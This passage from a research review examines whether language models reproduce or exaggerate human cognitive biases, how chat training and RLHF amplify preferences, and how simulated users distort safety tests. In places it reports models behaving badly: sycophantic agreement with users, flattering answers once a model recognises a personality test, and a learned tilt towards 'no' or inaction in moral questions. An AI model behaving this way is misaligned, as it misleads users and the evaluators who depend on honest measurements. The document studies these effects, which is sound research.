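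gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named an experiment. Even then it judged the lines correctly, since its replies gave the right answer before overriding it to follow the group. Conformity also depended on familiar content. When symbols replaced the lines, the rate fell by about half to 39.2 percent, almost exactly Asch's figure. A researcher who had run only the symbol version would have reported an excellent match with people, even though the model never conformed without the mention of an experiment.

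The name had no such effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which conformed in less than 1 percent of trials with or without it. They reacted only when the prompt also assigned the agreeable persona:

| Named experiment, agreeable persona | Textbook content | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B's conformity nearly vanished once the familiar content was gone, as recall predicts. In gpt-oss-120B, most of the effect survived, which fits a general script better. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models sometimes misread the symbols, making errors up to 10 percent of the time even when they answered alone.

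The framing effect is better evidence than conformity that models act out the textbook account. When the prompt didn't name the effect, gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option 99.4 percent of the time under gain wording and 37.5 percent under loss wording. This gap is about two to three times the 22 to 33 points found in later human studies. It was even larger with invented content, where the model had no published percentages to recall. A model can infer what to do from the word "conformity", but "framing" doesn't reveal which option goes with which wording, so the model has to know the expected pattern to produce it.

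Anchoring doesn't fit the explanation that models act out the textbook account. Textbooks illustrate anchoring with general-knowledge questions, but on those questions the anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers under any persona, even when the prompt announced a study of anchoring bias. Anchoring was strong on questions about invented quantities, and naming the experiment changed it little.

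The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of the money already spent on it. In nine of the 12 combinations of name, content and persona, the earlier spending made no difference to gpt-oss-120B's choices, and in the other three the difference was at most 1.9 points. If the model acted out every experiment it could name, this effect should have appeared too. The scenarios may have made the sensible choice too obvious, because they stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective.

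### Refusals and personas

The group experiment repeats a classic study in which people favoured their own group even when the groups were meaningless, such as those who prefer Klee's paintings and those who prefer Kandinsky's. gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 10 to 24 percent of trials with no persona and in less than 5 percent with either persona. When it did divide the points in the named experiment, its own group's advantage was about 21 to 25 percent of the total with textbook groups and 13 to 15 percent with invented ones, compared with 35 percent in people. With the sceptical persona, the advantage was only about 8 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the refusals leave a different selection of replies in each condition.

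The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. In the named framing experiment, it reversed the effect, with gaps of −32 points for the textbook scenario and −46 for the invented one. Ignoring the wording would give a gap near zero. Reversing the expected result requires some information about what that result is, so the reversal suggests that the model was responding to the aim of the study. But the invented scenario also had a gap of −14 points without the name, which this reading doesn't explain.

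In one of the two failed experiments, another participant asked the model for something costly, in some runs after doing it a favour. The agreeable persona always agreed and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not there had been a favour. This is caricature in the sense of *CoMPosT*, because a single sentence about someone's character determined almost every answer and left the favour little room to have an effect.

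The other failed experiment tested for false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Instead, gpt-oss-120B underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Its estimates would have been reasonable for a human population, but the "others" were more samples from the same model, and those samples agreed with one another far more than people do.

### What the benchmark leaves open

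All the results except those on conformity come from a single model, and the conformity results showed that models can react very differently to the name. Each kind of content was tested with only one fixed scenario, so the larger framing gap with invented content may be due to that particular story. The temperature of 0.7 probably exaggerated the percentages somewhat. If each answer were a single random pick, 83.3 percent at that setting would correspond to about 75 percent at temperature 1, which is still twice the human rate.

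The most important missing test is to give the experiment the wrong name in the prompt, for example by calling the line task a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed, then any mention of a psychology experiment might be enough to trigger the behaviour. If it stopped, the word "conformity" would have caused the behaviour, either as an instruction or as a cue to Asch's experiment. Bose proposes this test but hasn't run it.

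### Recognising an experiment without being told

Most studies of models don't name the experiment, so the textbook explanation works only if models can recognise it unaided, which they often can. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from 576 published simulations and had them infer each one's purpose. They were right in 65.2 percent of cases overall and about 84 percent for studies of conformity and peer influence. In a smaller pilot review of 39 papers, older models were right in 50.8 percent of cases.

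But a model can recognise an experiment without acting it out. The newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested never shifted significantly towards a word that clearly didn't fit. Those were different models from the six in the audit, but they probably recognise conformity experiments at least as well.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, examined a game in which pairs of models earn points for choosing the same letter and gradually settle on a shared convention. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether these resembled any known theory. Most identified a coordination game and gave the best next move. They conclude that the models' behaviour can't be distinguished from reproducing known findings. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that a model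 can recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, and that models in cooperation games often behave differently from the people in published experiments.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports that hiding the purpose of a study can change the results. In one simulation of friendship and enmity among three agents, theory predicts balanced arrangements, such as two people with a common enemy becoming friends. When the prompt listed all the relationships, 60.7 percent of the groups ended up balanced, compared with 34.4 percent when the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. The paper attributes the drop mainly to hiding the theory. However, agents that don't know who likes whom would find balance harder to reach even if they had never come across the theory.

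*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* reports a broader test of ten models on 12 classic studies. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed none or went the other way, which we wouldn't expect if models readily acted out famous experiments. In the disease problem, the models often chose the safe option under both wordings, as gpt-oss-120B (one of the ten) did for Bose without the name. Telling the models to act as participants in a psychological study didn't improve agreement with the human results on average. Agreement rose noticeably for 15 of 45 hypotheses and fell noticeably for another 15.

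Of the effects that went in the right direction, excluding those where the human effect was close to zero, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the published size. More of these were too large than too small. So models can exaggerate some famous effects while often failing to reproduce others.

### Evidence against simple recall

GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished experiments about as well as those of published ones, and GPT-4o extended its judgments of human faces to macaque faces. Neither model could have done this by remembering a specific result.

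In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a much larger set of experiments, 258 in all, on common-sense reasoning and compared the average answers with people's. To test recall, they also asked models to name the paper that an experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, giving the exact title in 29 of 175 cases (16.6 percent). How close it came to the right title barely predicted how well its answers matched people's (r = 0.108, p = 0.184). The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.26, so recall of the title would explain at most about 7 percent of the variation in fit. This is good evidence against recall of specific papers as the reason for the match, but a model can know what a kind of study usually shows without knowing any title.

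Familiar wording can still strongly influence a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from published research and altered a few words, or even a single letter, to change the meaning. They then had 374 people and several models rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

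| | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54 in people and 0.99 in GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved more, by 1.18 points on average. Reliance on familiar wording therefore made the raw difference smaller than in people, which is the opposite of exaggeration. If an experiment's conditions differ by one crucial word, an effect that is large in people could fail to appear in such a model.

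### Choices between money now and money later

Some published effects appear in models and others don't, which is hard to explain if models simply repeat the literature. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports such a mixture for choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Models became more patient when the amounts were larger, as people do. They also treated gains and losses differently, and their choices changed when the options stated explicitly that choosing one reward meant getting nothing at the other date.

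But the models didn't devalue delayed rewards in the human way. Two standard formulas for the present value V of an amount A after a delay t are

exponential: V = A × exp(−kt)

hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. People are closer to the hyperbolic formula, which allows their preferences to reverse. With k = 1.5 per year, $100 in a year is worth $40 now, so someone would rather take $50 today. If both payments move five years further away, the $50 is worth about $5.90 and the $100 is worth $10, so the same person prefers to wait. Under the exponential formula, the extra five years reduce both values by the same factor and the preference never changes. The models followed the exponential formula.

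The models also showed no decimal effect, a human tendency to respond differently to round amounts such as $25.00 and uneven ones such as $25.12. The study presents both differences from human behavior as evidence that the models weren't just reproducing published findings. The missing decimal effect is weak evidence because few textbooks mention the effect. Hyperbolic discounting is far better known, so its absence is stronger evidence. But exponential discounting is the standard rational model in economics, and the language models may have learned that instead.

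The study proposes associations in ordinary language as another source of the effects that did appear. In the numerical representations that models use for words, large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future. Such associations could produce a human-like bias even without text about psychology in the training data. The link is a correlation, and a stronger test would be to change these representations and see whether the models' choices change.

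### Which exaggerated effects it could explain

The strongest support for the textbook explanation comes from gpt-oss-120B's framing and conformity results, but only when the prompt names the experiment. Bini and colleagues also found that a warning about prospect theory backfired, which fits the explanation because describing an effect can apparently bring it out even when the model is told to avoid it.

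Acting out the textbook account could contribute to the framing gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found, since their scenarios closely follow the disease problem. But nobody named the experiment, and the gaps weren't limited to disease. A direct response to words such as "lost" and "saved", made more uniform by low variation, would explain the gaps equally well. Acting out the textbook account could also contribute to the choice effect in GPT-4o's essays about Putin.

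Of the 156 scenario experiments, the most informative are those in which people showed no effect. A model that recalled the published results should show no effect there either, but the three models usually produced significant ones. They could do so by generally expecting whatever a scenario emphasises to matter. If each call contained only one version of the scenario, the model would have had to infer what the researchers were varying, and the passages that Cui and colleagues highlighted may have made that easier. Researchers could check this by asking models to guess each experiment's hypothesis, then comparing the effects when they guess correctly with the effects when they don't.

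Face judgments and anchoring need a different explanation, because GPT-4o didn't recognise the faces and no textbook could have supplied answers about invented quantities.

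## Moral dilemmas and the part played by chat training

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that chat models exaggerate a human preference for inaction. Most of the models also lean towards answering "no" to moral questions, which people don't. A model that acts out textbook accounts should show only the effects that textbooks describe, so it shouldn't have this second tendency. The paper's last experiment links both tendencies to chat training.

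### A stronger preference for doing nothing

*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* defines omission bias as a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action when the outcome is the same. In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The models either played a participant or gave advice.

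*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which 13 of the 22 scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work. In these, the models usually favoured inaction, and did so more often than people. They preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule, so respect for rules alone does not explain the preference. Many classic dilemmas cannot separate the two because the action also breaks a rule, as when someone pushes a man in front of a trolley.

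The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these.

An earlier paper, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), reports a similar pattern in choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but were more uncompromising. They could appear so because their answers varied little, even without stronger moral conviction.

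### Separating inaction from the word "no"

If a question asks whether to act, "no" means doing nothing. A model that merely favours the word "no" will then seem to favour inaction. Cheung and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered second study with 474 people, using reworded dilemmas in which the options stayed the same but "yes" and "no" changed places. (The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490 participants and names GPT-4o as the one model without a tendency to answer "no".)

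404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with a roommate who needs help while you have an important meeting. The first three rows below follow its example, and the fourth completes the pattern.

| Situation | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in the meeting | Do you leave to help? | Acting, helping | Not acting, not helping |
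| You are in the meeting | Do you stay rather than help? | Not acting, not helping | Acting, helping |
| You are with your roommate before the meeting | Do you go to the meeting? | Acting, not helping | Not acting, helping |
| You are with your roommate before the meeting | Do you stay and help? | Not acting, helping | Acting, not helping |

The first two rows separate inaction from the word "no". Let a be the share that would act if the wording made no difference, and n the number of points by which "no" attracts answers. Then

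share acting when "yes" means acting = a − n

share acting when "no" means acting = a + n

The average of the shares of cases in which a model acts under the two wordings is a, and half the difference between those shares is n. A model that always answers "no" acts in 0 percent of cases under one wording and 100 percent under the other, so a is 50 percent and n is 50 points. Such a model has no preference about acting. For a model that never acts, a and n are both 0. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested tended both to answer "no" and to avoid acting.

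A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" versions, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The models' raw differences were about two to seven times the human one.

Distinguishing a preference for inaction from a wish to help also requires changing the situation, as in the last two rows of the table. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't.

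The models' 50 percent looks like the human result but probably has a different cause. On the bell curve used for the framing results, 50 percent corresponds to a preference of 0 and 99.25 percent to a preference of about 2.4. If helping and inaction each add a constant amount to the preference, that amount is about 1.2 for both. The two amounts cancel out when helping requires action and add up when it doesn't. This calculation treats the four models as one, although some may have been far above 50 percent and others far below.

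Being forced to choose may also contribute to the "no" answers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models tended to choose "Maybe" when the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", so "no" may partly be the closest they can get to not committing when "Maybe" is unavailable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were also highly sensitive to label changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A fair test therefore has to balance the labels as well as the wording.

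### One model family at different stages of training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat-trained version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chat-trained version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur showed neither.

A base model that answered at random would also appear unbiased, so its result is weak evidence on its own. Centaur makes the comparison more convincing because its additional training taught it to predict people's choices. That training didn't produce the biases, so further training alone can't explain them. The biases must have something to do with what chat training rewards or demonstrates.

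The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that chat models absorbed omission bias from human writing and exaggerated it. If the base model understood the dilemmas, it learned from that writing without acquiring the bias. The chat version may lean towards inaction because its developers and raters preferred cautious advice, in which case its resemblance to people is partly accidental. But the comparison covers only one model family, and Cheung and colleagues conclude only that chat training is the likely source.

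### How a mild preference becomes a near-certain answer

Training on human feedback usually begins with people comparing two replies to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / [ 1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)) ]

If 60 percent of raters prefer A, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

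average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π stands for the chat model's probabilities and π_base for the base model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first have moved from the second, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

where y is a reply.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to recommend acting or waiting, and 60 percent of raters prefer waiting. With β = 0.1, the odds that the chat model recommends waiting become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it does so 98 percent of the time. The 60/40 split among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers because the formula maximises the raters' preference rather than reproducing the proportion who hold it.

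Raters may also prefer whatever sounds most typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the reply that a base model considered more probable more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* relates this to research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Its formula for the reward is

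r(y) = u(y) + α × ln π_base(y)

where u is the reply's real usefulness and α is the extra reward for being typical. (The full formula also has a noise term.) The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this may reflect clarity, since equally correct replies can still differ in how well they are written.

Putting this reward into the solution above gives, for a choice between two answers,

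log odds after training = (1 + α/β) × log odds before + (difference in u)/β

The first term enlarges a preference that the base model already has. The second can create a preference that it lacks, or reverse one. With equal usefulness and α = 0.57, an answer that the base model gives 60 percent of the time changes as follows:

| β | Multiplier of the log odds | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
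| 1 | 1.57 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 99% |

This could enlarge a framing effect considerably. If a base model chooses the safe option 60 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under the other, training with β = 0.1 moves the shares to 94 and 6 percent, widening the gap from 20 points to 88. But if the original shares are 70 and 60 percent, they become 99.7 and 94 percent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 6.

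The direction of these changes is better supported than their size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), and that estimate may not apply to one-word answers. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution.

The reward model may add to the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points out that a model trained on people's preferences can strengthen a weak association between some feature and those preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists agreement with the user, length and formatting among the rater preferences that easily pass into the final model.

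Feedback from raters probably isn't the only cause of uniform answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models picked the same option in more than 94 percent of calls when every option should have been equally likely. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning. For some choices, the leading option's score was more than 14 points above the others, giving it odds of over a million to one at temperature 1. Even at temperature 2, the odds would be about 1,100 to 1, so raising the temperature can't restore variety.

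### Biases that appeared after chat training

Several experiments have compared the same model before and after chat training. An early one, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), tested for three human biases in the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families.

To test the certainty effect, a model first chose between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. It then chose between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The ratio of probabilities is the same in both pairs, but certainty makes the $3,000 more attractive to people. The decoy effect is the tendency to favor a product more when a clearly worse version of it is added to the options. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

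The bias score is the share of answers in the expected direction when the biasing element is present, minus the share when it is absent. The third column shows an instruction-tuned model, and the fourth shows a later model that was also trained with RLHF.

| Bias | GPT-3 base model | Instruction tuning | Plus RLHF | Mistral, base → chat | T5, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
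| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 → 0.26 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.15 → 0.20 |
| Decoy effect, dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.02 → −0.18 |

In Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 experiment, the share choosing the 3,000 option rose from 35 to 80 percent, a score of 0.45. Only the GPT-3 version with RLHF exceeded that, so chat training can increase a bias without making it larger than the human one. The comparison is loose because the models always gave their most likely answer and the amounts varied.

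Some models that scored near zero probably have a bias that the test didn't detect. In the decoy experiment, the GPT-3 base model nearly always picked the last option, so its answers couldn't reveal a preference between products. Adding a few unrelated examples of the question format raised the certainty score of Mistral's base version from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the chat version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed close to zero. Chat training can therefore reveal a bias just by teaching a model to answer the question.

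Later chat models weren't always more biased. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 had a certainty score of 0.20, compared with 0.43 for the GPT-3 version with RLHF. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

### Exchanging the training data

To find out where such biases originate, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both their own and each other's instruction data. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases. If the instruction data determine the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if the earlier training on ordinary text (pretraining) determines them, models built on the same base should have similar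 biases.

Models with the same pretrained base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The silhouette score measures how clearly groups are separated, where 1 means perfect separation and about 0 means heavy overlap. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

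Itzhak and his co-authors conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Their evidence favours pretraining over the choice of instruction data, but at a score of 0.104 the groups overlap heavily. On average, two models with different bases were only about 12 percent further apart in their biases than two with the same base. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so pretraining data may not explain all of that difference.

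More importantly, every model in the exchange had received instruction tuning. The experiment explains why tuned models differ from one another, but it can't show how biased they would have been without tuning. Both sets of instructions could have strengthened the same bias. The controlled experiment also used example replies rather than human feedback, so it didn't test the process the reward formula describes.

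The scores before and after the original tuning show that it made a large difference:

| Bias | OLMo, base → tuned | T5, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

On the first two, the base models score close to zero and the tuned ones move in opposite directions. After the exchange, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models positive ones. So something learned or built in before tuning influences the direction, though it hardly shows in the base models' answers. Itzhak and his co-authors call this a latent bias, which they infer from the tuned models rather than measure directly.

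Chance during training also affects a model's biases. Models retrained on their original instruction data had average bias scores that correlated only at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original tuned models. Some of the mismatch comes from the retraining method, which used less computation, but a comparison between one base model and one chat model, like the one in Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact size of the difference it found.

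### Learning to agree with the user

Studying sycophancy shows more directly what chat training changes, because researchers can compare the same internal components before and after it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads carry a stated opinion towards the answer, and the base model already had them. The ten with the strongest effects in the chat model averaged 0.116 there, compared with 0.051 in the base model. The heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed.

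*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never changed their answers to follow such cues. They had a faint internal trace of the bias, and chat training made it three to five times stronger. Such a trace can exist in a base model without being strong enough to change its answer. Chat training may also make models use everything in the prompt more, so these results don't show that it affects only agreement.

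In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, base models followed majorities more than chat models did. A user's opinion may work differently, because models have little concept of a user before chat training. *Tracing mechanisms* had to reword the opinion for the base model, which hadn't learned that "I" refers to the user and "you" to the model. Chat training could therefore increase agreement with the user while reducing the influence of repeated answers from other people.

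### Answers that make a good impression

People often describe themselves too favourably in questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested language models for this bias with 100 personality questions, each answered on a five-point scale. They put either one question or several in each conversation. With several, a model could more easily identify the questions as a personality test.

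When the number of questions in a batch rose from one to 20, GPT-4's score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20, and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations. These are human standard deviations, so the narrow spread of GPT-4's own scores can't have inflated the figure. The shift is large by human standards, but it may not be larger than the human bias, because no people answered the questions in batches of different sizes.

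| Model | Shift from 1 to 10 questions, in human SDs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |

Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as asking it five questions at once. Wording the questions negatively reduced the shift in its answers to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with any statement may explain part of the shift but not all. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, which is evidence against the explanation that GPT-4 was recalling the published test.

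*AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* suggests that the shift comes from the last stage of training, in which people choose the replies they prefer. That is plausible, but Salecha and colleagues tested no base models. Llama 2 had also learned from human feedback, yet its answers shifted less than a fifth as much as Llama 3's. Recognising the test isn't enough to explain the size of the shift either. Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 could all identify the test from five questions more than 90 percent of the time, but Claude 3's answers shifted less than those of the other two.

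Newer models still give flattering answers on most traits. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 1.56 human standard deviations above the human average for conscientiousness and 1.06 below it for neuroticism. Its score for extraversion was almost exactly average, although people generally see that trait as desirable too.

### Does chat training create biases or resize them?

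If chat training only amplified biases learned in pretraining, each bias would keep its direction, and a chat model would have no bias that its base model lacked. The research on sycophancy and Mistral's hidden certainty effect both fit this pattern. The preference for "no" doesn't fit unless the base version of Llama 3.1 had a weak form of it that its answers didn't reveal. Rewards for caution could also have created the preference, through the second term of the formula.

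Chat training sometimes has little effect on a bias. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5 to judge research proposals, and both were far too optimistic. The base model recognised 19.0 percent of the unsound proposals and the chat model 19.2 percent. When the prompt demanded strict judgment, these shares rose to 98.7 and 89.3 percent, so the base model reacted more strongly. Chat training may also remove a bias. *CogBias* (2026) found almost no stereotyping in the models it tested and attributes this to safety training, but calls the link correlational because it did not compare models trained in different ways.

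The largest comparison suggests that the effect of chat training depends on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 120 pairs of base and chat models to predict more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds. Base models beat their chat counterparts by nearly 10 to 1. Chat models predicted people better in one-shot textbook games and choices between lotteries, as they did in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that chat training pulls models towards the behaviour that theory recommends. This improves predictions while people roughly follow the theory, but worsens them once people start rewarding and punishing one another for earlier moves.

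## Models as stand-ins for people in safety research

Most models that safety researchers use in place of people are chat models, so distortions from chat training can carry over into safety results. These stand-ins mainly serve as users in tests of AI assistants, as targets in tests of how well a model persuades or manipulates, and as judges in research on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

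The first reason to use models as stand-ins for people is that they are cheaper and faster to test. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected more than 75,000 judgments from models but only 507 from people. To get those 507, they recruited about 690 participants and paid them roughly £10 to £20 an hour. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people to find 68 with suitable beliefs about COVID-19.

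Researchers can also argue for simulated participants on ethical grounds, because no real person is left with a false belief. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked with models, some of which had a harmful hidden incentive. That incentive doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief.

### Users who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles requests to an airline or a shop. People and models played the same customers in 165 tasks, and the assistant was always GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of messages with each feature.

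| | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to volunteer their details at once and rarely got angry. The assistant completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. A developer who used the simulator with the highest completion rate would see about 22 failures per 100 tasks instead of 36, missing about four in ten of the failures that occur with people.

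The benchmark's scoring is rough, since people said that 70.6 percent of the conversations it marked as failures were successful. But it scored conversations with people and with simulators the same way, so the difference between the two groups is still informative.

The error varies in size and direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users overstated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated users were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other speakers.

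These errors matter more once simulated users are used in training, as *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes. An assistant trained with simulated customers who give their phone number before it asks gets little practice asking for it.

### Targets that are too easy or too hard to persuade

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then played the original posters and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

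Half of the replies had worked on people, so an accurate stand-in should accept about half. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent. A safety team could therefore conclude from the same arguments that a persuasive model is alarming or fairly harmless, depending on which stand-in the team chose. All eight models agreed with people on individual replies only slightly more often than chance.

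Using a model as a stand-in can also make the wrong persuader look more dangerous. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 tried to change the beliefs of people and of simulated targets. Another persuader only repeated a sentence such as "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. When an ordinary language model played the target, its belief moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale after the repetition than after GPT-5's arguments.

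Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by their effect on this target, and the bare repetition came second, ahead of four leading models. It came last with a different target, a program that keeps explicit probabilities for several related beliefs and updates them after each message. They didn't test the bare repetition on people, but it would be surprising if people found it more convincing than the arguments of most leading models.

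### The people whom an average hides

A model standing in for people can also match their average persuasion but miss the people who are most affected. In one part of the study by Moore and colleagues, 44 people moved by about 4 points on average and 40 people moved by about 44, so the overall average of 23 points describes neither group well. The method always divides people into groups, so there may not be two distinct kinds of people, but their reactions did differ widely.

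*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that models miss much of this variation. In the study, 391 people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with three statements before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person, using the person's initial rating, demographic details and personality scores. The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by smaller amounts.

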